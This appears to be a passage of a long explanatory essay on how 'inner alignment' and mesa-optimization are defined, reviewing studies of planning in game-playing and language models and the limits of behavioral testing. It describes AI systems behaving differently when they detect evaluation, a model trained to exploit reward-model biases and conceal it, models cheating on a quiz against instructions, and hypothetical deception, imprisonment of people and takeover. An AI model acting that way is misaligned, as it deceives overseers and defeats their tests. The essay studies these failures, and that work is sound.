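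This is close to a real version of Barnett's rover, because one part of the system finds the right answer and another part determines what the system does. The resemblance is imperfect because the rover competently reaches the wrong place, whereas a missed checkmate looks more like a lapse in skill, unless one describes the network as pursuing safe positions for their own sake. Sandmann and colleagues also ran their causal tests on only one network and did not work out exactly how its last layers produce the caution. Still, the look-ahead in this network did not cause its bad moves.

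### Planning in language models

There is less evidence about language models. Researchers have predicted some of a model's upcoming words from its internal activity, but Jenner and colleagues point out that this work did not focus on whether that information affects the word the model is currently choosing.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes for the end of the line, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model therefore represented an option it would not normally have taken, and its choice of ending shaped the words that led up to it. This is planning with more than one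 candidate, but the experiment did not show that the model scores rhymes against an explicit objective, and it did not involve misaligned behavior.

Taufeeque and colleagues note that this study's explanations come from interventions on particular prompts and are valid only for those prompts, whereas a description of a network's learned connections, like theirs for Sokoban, applies to every input. A model that plans its rhymes may use quite different methods elsewhere. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, even though the task seems to call for a general procedure.

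### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a user asks for the cheapest way to travel to Paris, such a model might list a train, a bus and a flight, look up the prices, and choose the bus. The candidates and the comparison are both in the text, so researchers can find them without a probe.

Sometimes the developers' software compares the options. A program could have the model write 100 separate answers, score them, and return the best, much as Leela's search uses its network. That search is programmed, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer's search in the 2019 sense. But training can also produce a model that compares options within a single chain of reasoning, without anyone programming the comparison. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can do this by making successful chains more likely. Bush and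 colleagues liken how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, corrects itself in its text to how their Sokoban agent revises its plans.

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, counts reasoning of this kind as learned optimization. In *What is inner alignment?*, he describes inner alignment as the alignment of optimizers that a model learned in training, and says that a language model uses such an optimizer when it works through an optimization task step by step. He then gives an "almost formal" definition in four steps:

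1. A training algorithm produces an outer policy by giving it many different tasks, called inner problems, such as a series of new games.
2. The policy makes several attempts at each inner problem and remembers what happened, so it learns how to learn.
3. The policy never sees a reward while it works on a problem. It sees only observations, and the training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to adjust it.
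4. To do well, the policy must therefore learn its own representation of the reward. It is inner misaligned if this representation doesn't match the desired reward on the problems it meets after training.

Leike's simplest example uses slot machines that return observations instead of money. Suppose each machine shows some coins and some flashing lights, and the hidden reward is the number of coins. If the two numbers are always equal in training, the policy may learn to maximize lights instead. Later it tries one machine that shows 5 coins and 1 light, and another that shows 2 coins and 4 lights. It settles on the second machine and gets a reward of 2 instead of 5, although its method of trying machines and keeping the one it scores highest still works.

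This account is more exact about where the wrong objective comes from than the 2019 definition, but less strict about search. The policy might follow simple rules about what to try next, as with the slot-machine agents Demski discussed. Leike also says that the learned reward function is usually "implicit", by which he means that it may be hard for people to inspect. Even the maze agents that preferred a yellow object, his best experimental example, may not have searched.

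The account does suit language models well. A user can give a model a few worked examples of a new task, and the model has to infer the goal before it can plan. Leike worries that it may infer the wrong goal and then plan well for it. In the Paris example, the user's request supplied the objective, "cheapest", but training determined how the model turns such a request into a criterion for ranking options. If it ranks by ticket price and ignores a large baggage fee, the written search works properly but uses the wrong criterion.

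He thinks developers could correct such errors by retraining the policy on the new problems, as long as they can detect that the problems have changed and have a reward they trust for the new ones. This would reduce inner alignment to tasks that outer alignment already requires.

Whether a search in generated text is internal depends on what we count as part of the system. The text leaves the network as output and returns as input, so it is literally outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a neural network that implements an optimization process, which seems to exclude the text. But they also expected networks that can save and recall intermediate results to be better at learning to optimize. A reasoning model's text does the same job as the stored state of a Sokoban network, even though people can read it. The model and its text together produce the action,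 so it is more useful to treat the text as part of the system.

That makes the search internal, but the written version may not determine the answer. A model could write that the bus is cheapest and then book the flight, just as Leela's last layers can override a checkmate that earlier layers have found. Researchers can test this by changing the prices in the text. If raising the price of the bus changes the booking, the written comparison matters. If the model books the flight whatever the prices are, something else determines the choice.

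### Whether the search caused the failure

The studies differ in how much of the 2019 definition they support.

| Study | Does the network compare candidates? | Does it have an explicit objective? | Was the objective misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Probably, judging from examples | Not shown | Not shown |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024, Sokoban | No evidence found | No evidence found | Not shown |
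| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025, Sokoban | Yes | In part | It differed from the reward, harmlessly |
| Ruoss and colleagues, chess | Only through a programmed choice | Yes, a score chosen by the designers | Not shown |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cruz, chess | Some evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Not tested | Not shown | No, other layers overrode the look-ahead |
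| Lindsey and colleagues, language model | It represents several, but no scoring shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Ordinary training can evidently produce networks that plan, including at least one that chooses between competing plans. We therefore can no longer doubt the search claim on the grounds that mesa-optimizers might exist only in theory. But this does not show that competence requires mesa-optimizers. The chess results leave that question open because Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the internal workings of the network that provides the strongest evidence of skill without a programmed search.

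The second part of the claim, that dangerous competence requires search, has even less support. The clearest competent failures come from agents such as those in CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues did not claim that their agents search. The best evidence of search is from a Sokoban network that does what it was trained to do. None of these studies found a misaligned search and a competent failure in the same network, and none of the failures was dangerous.

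Finding both in one network would still not be enough, as the forgotten chess puzzles show. Suppose a maze agent walks to a red bucket and researchers discover that it compares routes. They would learn little from disabling the comparison, because an agent that can't plan may not reach anything. They would have to change only the criterion that ranks the routes. If the agent then walks to the blue door, the objective of its search was the cause. If it still walks to the bucket, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in a rule like the rover's that sets the search's destination.

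## How the definition affects research and testing

Researchers can change the criterion that ranks a model's plans only if the model has one and they can find it. This is largely why the people who argued over the 2019 definition cared about it. In his reply to the story of the three prisoners, Shah wrote that getting the definition right was important because solutions often depend on it.

### Reading an objective inside a model

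If inner alignment failures are misaligned searches, a developer can look for the search in a trained network, work out how it ranks options, and compare that criterion with the base objective. If they differ, she can retrain the model or try to change the criterion directly. In the maze agent, she would look for whatever scores the routes and check whether it responds to doors or to redness. She could do this while every door is still red, whereas a behavioral test can't reveal the problem until somebody builds a maze with a blue door.

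Barnett worried that such an inspection would pass the wrong models. A method that assumes a well-defined objective and a search would fail on the lander, which has neither. Shah had a similar doubt about interpretability tools, which show what a network computes. If a system is like Bob, the prisoner who works on his escape for an hour a day, a tool that looks for a single objective might report his evening chess game and miss the escape.

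Hubinger replied to Barnett that a fixed switch between objectives is easy to read. This is a good defense of inspecting whole agents, but not of using a tool that extracts only a search's criterion. Such a tool would show that the rover's planner selects fast routes but miss the rule that sends the rover to the crater.

Hubinger was more worried about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization. Imagine a rover that plans routes to ice. It finds through planning that hilltops are good places to spot ice, and begins to seek hilltops for their own sake. While planning for hilltops, it learns to value a full battery, and a month later it drives past ice to stay near its charger. An inspector who read its objective as "find ice" on the first day would have been right at the time, but that reading would now be out of date. Hubinger thought that such loops could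 run many layers deep and be quite difficult to disentangle. He added that even this agent would get its robust capabilities from search, so he saw it as a hard case for interpretability rather than a reason to give up the 2019 framework.

An inspector who thinks she has found an agent's objective can test this by changing it and seeing whether the behavior changes to match. The same test works on the lander, which follows a three-line rule and does no search. If an engineer changes "red" to "blue" in that rule, the lander will land on the blue pad. An inspector can therefore repair both kinds of agent by looking for whatever the behavior depends on, including rules like the lander's that she would miss if she looked only for the objective of a search.

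### Testing in new situations

The behavioral definition leads more naturally to work on training data and tests. Shah later described a plan in which developers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that gives it, and then look for new situations in which the model would act badly. When they find one, they add it to training or change the model's design so that it generalizes differently. They can do all this without knowing whether the model searches. Moving the coin in the CoinRun training levels was a repair of this kind.

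The limit of this approach is that developers can run only so many tests. Suppose an agent walks to a red bucket in one of every thousand mazes it will meet after release. If testers draw n mazes at random from the same mix, the probability that they never see the failure is:

0.999ⁿ

If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 mazes on average, the probability that testers see no failures is about 37% after 1,000 randomly chosen mazes and 0.7% after 5,000, so more testing helps. But if the agent fails only in mazes unlike any that the testers can build, they will see no failures however many they run.

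Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a formal result about language models. Let θ be a complete description of how a model would behave in every possible interaction, and let E be a testing procedure, which can observe only a finite set of interactions. Two descriptions θ and θ′ are behaviorally equivalent under E if they make every possible set of test results D equally likely:

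P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D

No way of judging the results can then distinguish the two models. A claim that a model fits θ can be verified under E only if no other description gives the same probabilities.

The theorem concerns models whose behavior depends on a signal that carries information about the test. A systematic difference in the wording of prompts is enough, even if it doesn't identify a test with certainty. For such models, Santos-Grueiro argues, a perfect score shows only that the model complies under those test conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model is flexible enough to act on the signal and that evaluators see only its behavior.

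For example, one agent might walk to doors in every maze, while another walks to doors if the maze has a gray border and to red things otherwise. If every test maze has a gray border, ten thousand tests will produce the same results for both.

Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The model complied perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied the same purpose. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this. Because he trained the model to behave conditionally, the example shows that such models can exist, but not how often training produces them by accident.

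The dependence on the signal may be a strategy or a quirk of the training data. Santos-Grueiro points out that the theorem covers both, because they look the same during the tests. The result therefore applies both to a mesa-optimizer that hides its objective and to a set of habits that happens to include a reaction to gray borders.

He concludes that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model. This is a reason to use interpretability, but not to look only for searches, since a part of the network that detects gray borders would be worth finding in either kind of agent. Looking inside does not automatically remove the limit, because researchers who record a network's activity on a hundred prompts still have a finite sample of situations. They overcome the limit only when they can describe what the network's connections do for any input, as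 the 2025 Sokoban study tried to do.

### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), summarized in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a staged exercise in which researchers tried internal and external methods together. One team secretly trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. For example, if a reward model gave extra points for bulleted lists, the language model would add lists that nobody needed. The team also trained the language model not to reveal what it was doing.

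Other teams, who did not know the objective, then had to find it. Their methods included behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams identified both the hidden objective and the specific biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failed team is weak evidence about which kind of access mattered most, but the result is a reason not to expect a developer to learn a model's objective from conversation alone.

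The exercise did not require the model to use search. The model might have drafted several answers internally, estimated how a reward model would score each, and chosen the best, or it might equally have learned a separate habit for every bias. Knowing which would help predict whether the model would exploit a newly discovered bias, but the auditors could identify the objective and the biases without knowing which mechanism it used. Training data are useful evidence in both cases because they show what training encouraged.

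The audit also did not test a natural inner alignment failure, because the model learned to exploit biases that the first team rewarded it for exploiting. The experiment shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a planted objective, but not how well the same methods would find one that training produced by accident. *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark for auditing techniques, uses models with hidden "behaviors", a term that does not imply an underlying objective.

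### How recent papers use the terms

The AI Alignment Forum, where much of this debate took place, has a reference entry called *Inner Alignment* that, as of December 2024, still defined the problem as one about mesa-optimizers. One forum participant who preferred this narrow meaning had already begun to think it might be too late to keep it, because prominent people were using the general one.

Some papers now treat both mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as causes of inner alignment failure. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should control AI agents through monitoring, rules and sanctions as well as training. They describe mesa-optimization much as Hubinger and colleagues did, but add goal misgeneralization as a second mechanism. This usage works as long as readers keep the evidence for the two mechanisms separate. The CoinRun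 and cheese-maze results, which the paper describes at length, are evidence for goal misgeneralization but don't show whether mesa-optimization occurs.

Pierucci and colleagues also cite research in which language models chose between many pairs of outcomes, and researchers used the choices to fit a utility score to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, and probes could recover the scores from the models' internal activity. These results are some evidence for internally represented values, which matter for the goal-based definition, but they don't show that the models use those values to compare plans.

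The survey *AI Deception* also switches between the two meanings, and here the switch affects a conclusion. It says deceptive alignment could result from goal misgeneralization combined with enough intelligence and awareness of the situation. But the CoinRun agents' misgeneralized goal was roughly "go right", and it is hard to see how a habit of going right would lead an agent to feign good behavior to avoid retraining. That would require the ability to foresee retraining and act to prevent it. Hubinger's 2020 scheme at least made this assumption explicit.

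Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, infers a mesa-objective from behavior alone. He gave seven language models a quiz that they could not pass honestly and told them not to cheat. Some tried to cheat anyway, and he interprets this as evidence of a "presumed mesa-objective" to "succeed at tasks by any means necessary". Cheating can suggest a behavioral objective, but a mesa-objective under the 2019 definition requires an internal search, and the experiment did not look for one.

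The description is too strong even as a behavioral objective. Ivanov reports that some models that tried to cheat found the correct answers but then stopped, explained that the quiz was impossible, and accepted failure, which a model pursuing success by any means would not have done. The models' training may also have rewarded finishing tasks even when that broke an instruction, in which case the rewards were the problem.

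At the other extreme, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, analyze image classifiers "as if" they were optimizers and decline to call them mesa-optimizers. One of their classifiers looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, engineers may give mistakes on pneumonia images 99 times the weight in training. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under this weighting is:

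p = 99q / (99q + (1 − q))

An image with a 1% chance of pneumonia should therefore get a prediction of 50%. Someone who knows q can work backward from the predictions to the weight, and so to the objective the classifier behaves as if it had. This objective is more informative than the bottle cap's trivial one because a single number accounts for the predictions on every image.

Autor and colleagues found that the weighting correctly expressed what people wanted but made the classifier learn less. When they trained without weights and applied the formula afterwards, the weighted loss on pneumonia was about 7% lower on average. Their explanation is that a heavily weighted classifier already does well by predicting pneumonia for nearly everything, so it gains little from telling images apart. They say "internal alignment" holds when training produces a model that does as well as possible on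 the training objective. This view is close to Wentworth's idea that inner failures come from incomplete optimization. The classifier falls short of its own objective on ordinary test images, even though there is no search, wrong goal or deliberate distribution shift.

Readers can't tell from the phrase "inner alignment failure" alone what a paper has found. Each definition calls for different evidence, and a negative result rules out different things under each one.

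| Definition | Evidence that would show a failure | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search-based | A search inside the model whose criterion differs from the base objective | The model has no misaligned search, though it may still fail competently in another way |
| Behavioral | Competent behavior toward the wrong end in a new situation | The model behaves acceptably in the situations tested and others like them |
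| Goal-based | An internal representation that guides behavior toward an end other than the intended one | The model has no such goal, though it may still have harmful habits |
| Wentworth's | Bad behavior that fuller optimization in the same training would have removed | More of the same training would not help, though different situations or rewards might |

A developer who finds no misaligned search in a model can conclude that it is safe from competent failures only by assuming that such failures require a misaligned search. Behavioral evidence can establish that a failure happened but not that a search caused it, so the developer can't use it to identify which part of the model to change.

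### Proposals to drop or replace the terms

Some researchers have concluded that the vocabulary does more harm than good. One post on the forum LessWrong called the terms "a magnet for confusion and debate". Its author complained of having to do background reading on a person to understand their claims. The post argued that we learn very little about a model by proving it is an optimizer, because a poor search can't plan much and clever enough heuristics can reach any goal. The author wanted a better way to distinguish a model's ability to change the world from its inclination to do so.

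In a reply, one person suggested measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to redirect a model toward a different goal. If a little training turns a red-seeking agent into one that reaches blue doors, then the agent already had the capacity and only its inclination was wrong. They cared whether a model was an optimizer only to the extent that this made it more effective, and would call the failure goal misgeneralization. But they also allowed that effective agents might have to be structured like optimizers, so renaming the failure wouldn't settle whether it requires internal search.

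Shah's 2023 criticism began with a quiz he gave to ten or more full-time alignment researchers. In one version, an AI system writes code changes, and human programmers reward it whenever they accept one. During training, they always judge the changes correctly. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless changes all day. Most researchers called this outer misalignment. In another version, the system wrote good code during training only to trick the programmers, and was already planning to take over. Nearly everyone called this inner misalignment.

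The two answers conflict because the second story is the first with more detail. If the detailed version is clearly inner misalignment, the short version can't be clearly outer misalignment. Shah also showed that the usual definitions don't settle the case, because two different objectives fit everything that happened in training. If the training objective was "write changes that a programmer judges useful", the system failed to adopt it. If the objective was "get a programmer to accept the change", the system pursued it perfectly and the objective itself was flawed.

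Asking only whether the training feedback was good is still ambiguous. If good feedback means rewarding good code, both stories are inner failures. If it means rewarding good code written for good reasons, the feedback in the second story was bad, which makes it an outer failure.

Ngo suggested in *Outer vs Inner Misalignment* that researchers classify a failure by its main cause, which could be incorrect rewards in training or the model's inductive biases. Shah thought this was an improvement but hard to make precise, since many failures have no single root cause. Someone who replied to Shah objected to the first method, arguing that it makes no sense to classify a failure by the rewards programmers would have given outside training, because those rewards had no effect on the model. This is right about what caused the failure, but those rewards do affect whether later training in those situations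 will fix it, as with the two teams who trained the maze agent.

Another respondent defended the distinction for systems that developers train by judging only their outward behavior. On this view, both stories are inner failures because the system never received a reward during training for doing something its programmers didn't want. The respondent agreed that the terms lose their meaning once developers also reward or penalize a system's internal thoughts. Shah replied that one could extend the definition to those cases, but it wouldn't help much with real failures, because most would be mixtures and somebody would have to decide how many pieces of bad feedback turn an inner failure into an outer one.

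He recommended using the two ideas to plan how to build a safe system, not to sort failures, and even for planning he preferred plainer phrases such as "feedback quality" and "data distribution". But he did not object to calling a learned optimizer "inner" and the algorithm that produced it "outer". He was therefore less critical of the 2019 paper's account of how a model is built than of the broad usage he had once favored.

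Others would clarify or replace the terms "inner" and "outer." *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends stating which requirements belong to the reward function and which belong to the training process. If people don't say who was responsible for preventing a kidnapping, they may disagree about which kind of failure it is. They may feel that the designers of a very general system should tell it not to kidnap anyone, but that a narrow system should learn this by itself. Another researcher switched to "evaluation breakdown" and "high-level distribution shift" because the original terms mean different things to different people.

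Alex Turner objects to the terminology, and in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* he also criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want and then making a model care only about that objective. Suppose people who want diamonds reward a system according to how many diamonds an evaluator expects each of its plans to produce. A system that adopts this objective perfectly cares about high evaluations, not diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist for any evaluator of this kind.

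He compares a reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without looking like it. Developers should therefore ask what a reward will teach a model, and don't need to write one that would be safe for a powerful agent to maximize. He adds that human values didn't form by closely matching the brain's reward system, so a plan that requires such a match rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

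Turner's argument exposes a problem with treating every gap between a model's objective and its reward as a failure. The agent rewarded for reaching doors might instead learn to search for ways out of the building, which is what its builders wanted. It would be misaligned under the 2019 wording, even though it would serve them better than an agent that walks into closets. Comparing the model's goal with what people want, as Ngo's preprint does, avoids this result.

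Turner acknowledges that the objection does not apply to every use of the terms. He quotes Paul Christiano, who mostly uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for the two steps of one particular strategy, and doubts that anyone can look at a system and say which part is which. Turner also praises Hubinger's later framework, training stories, in which developers describe how the model they hope to get would work inside and explain why their training should produce it. A developer could write such a story about a model that searches or one that doesn't. She would still need to check that training had produced the model in the story, by looking inside it, testing it in new situations, or both.
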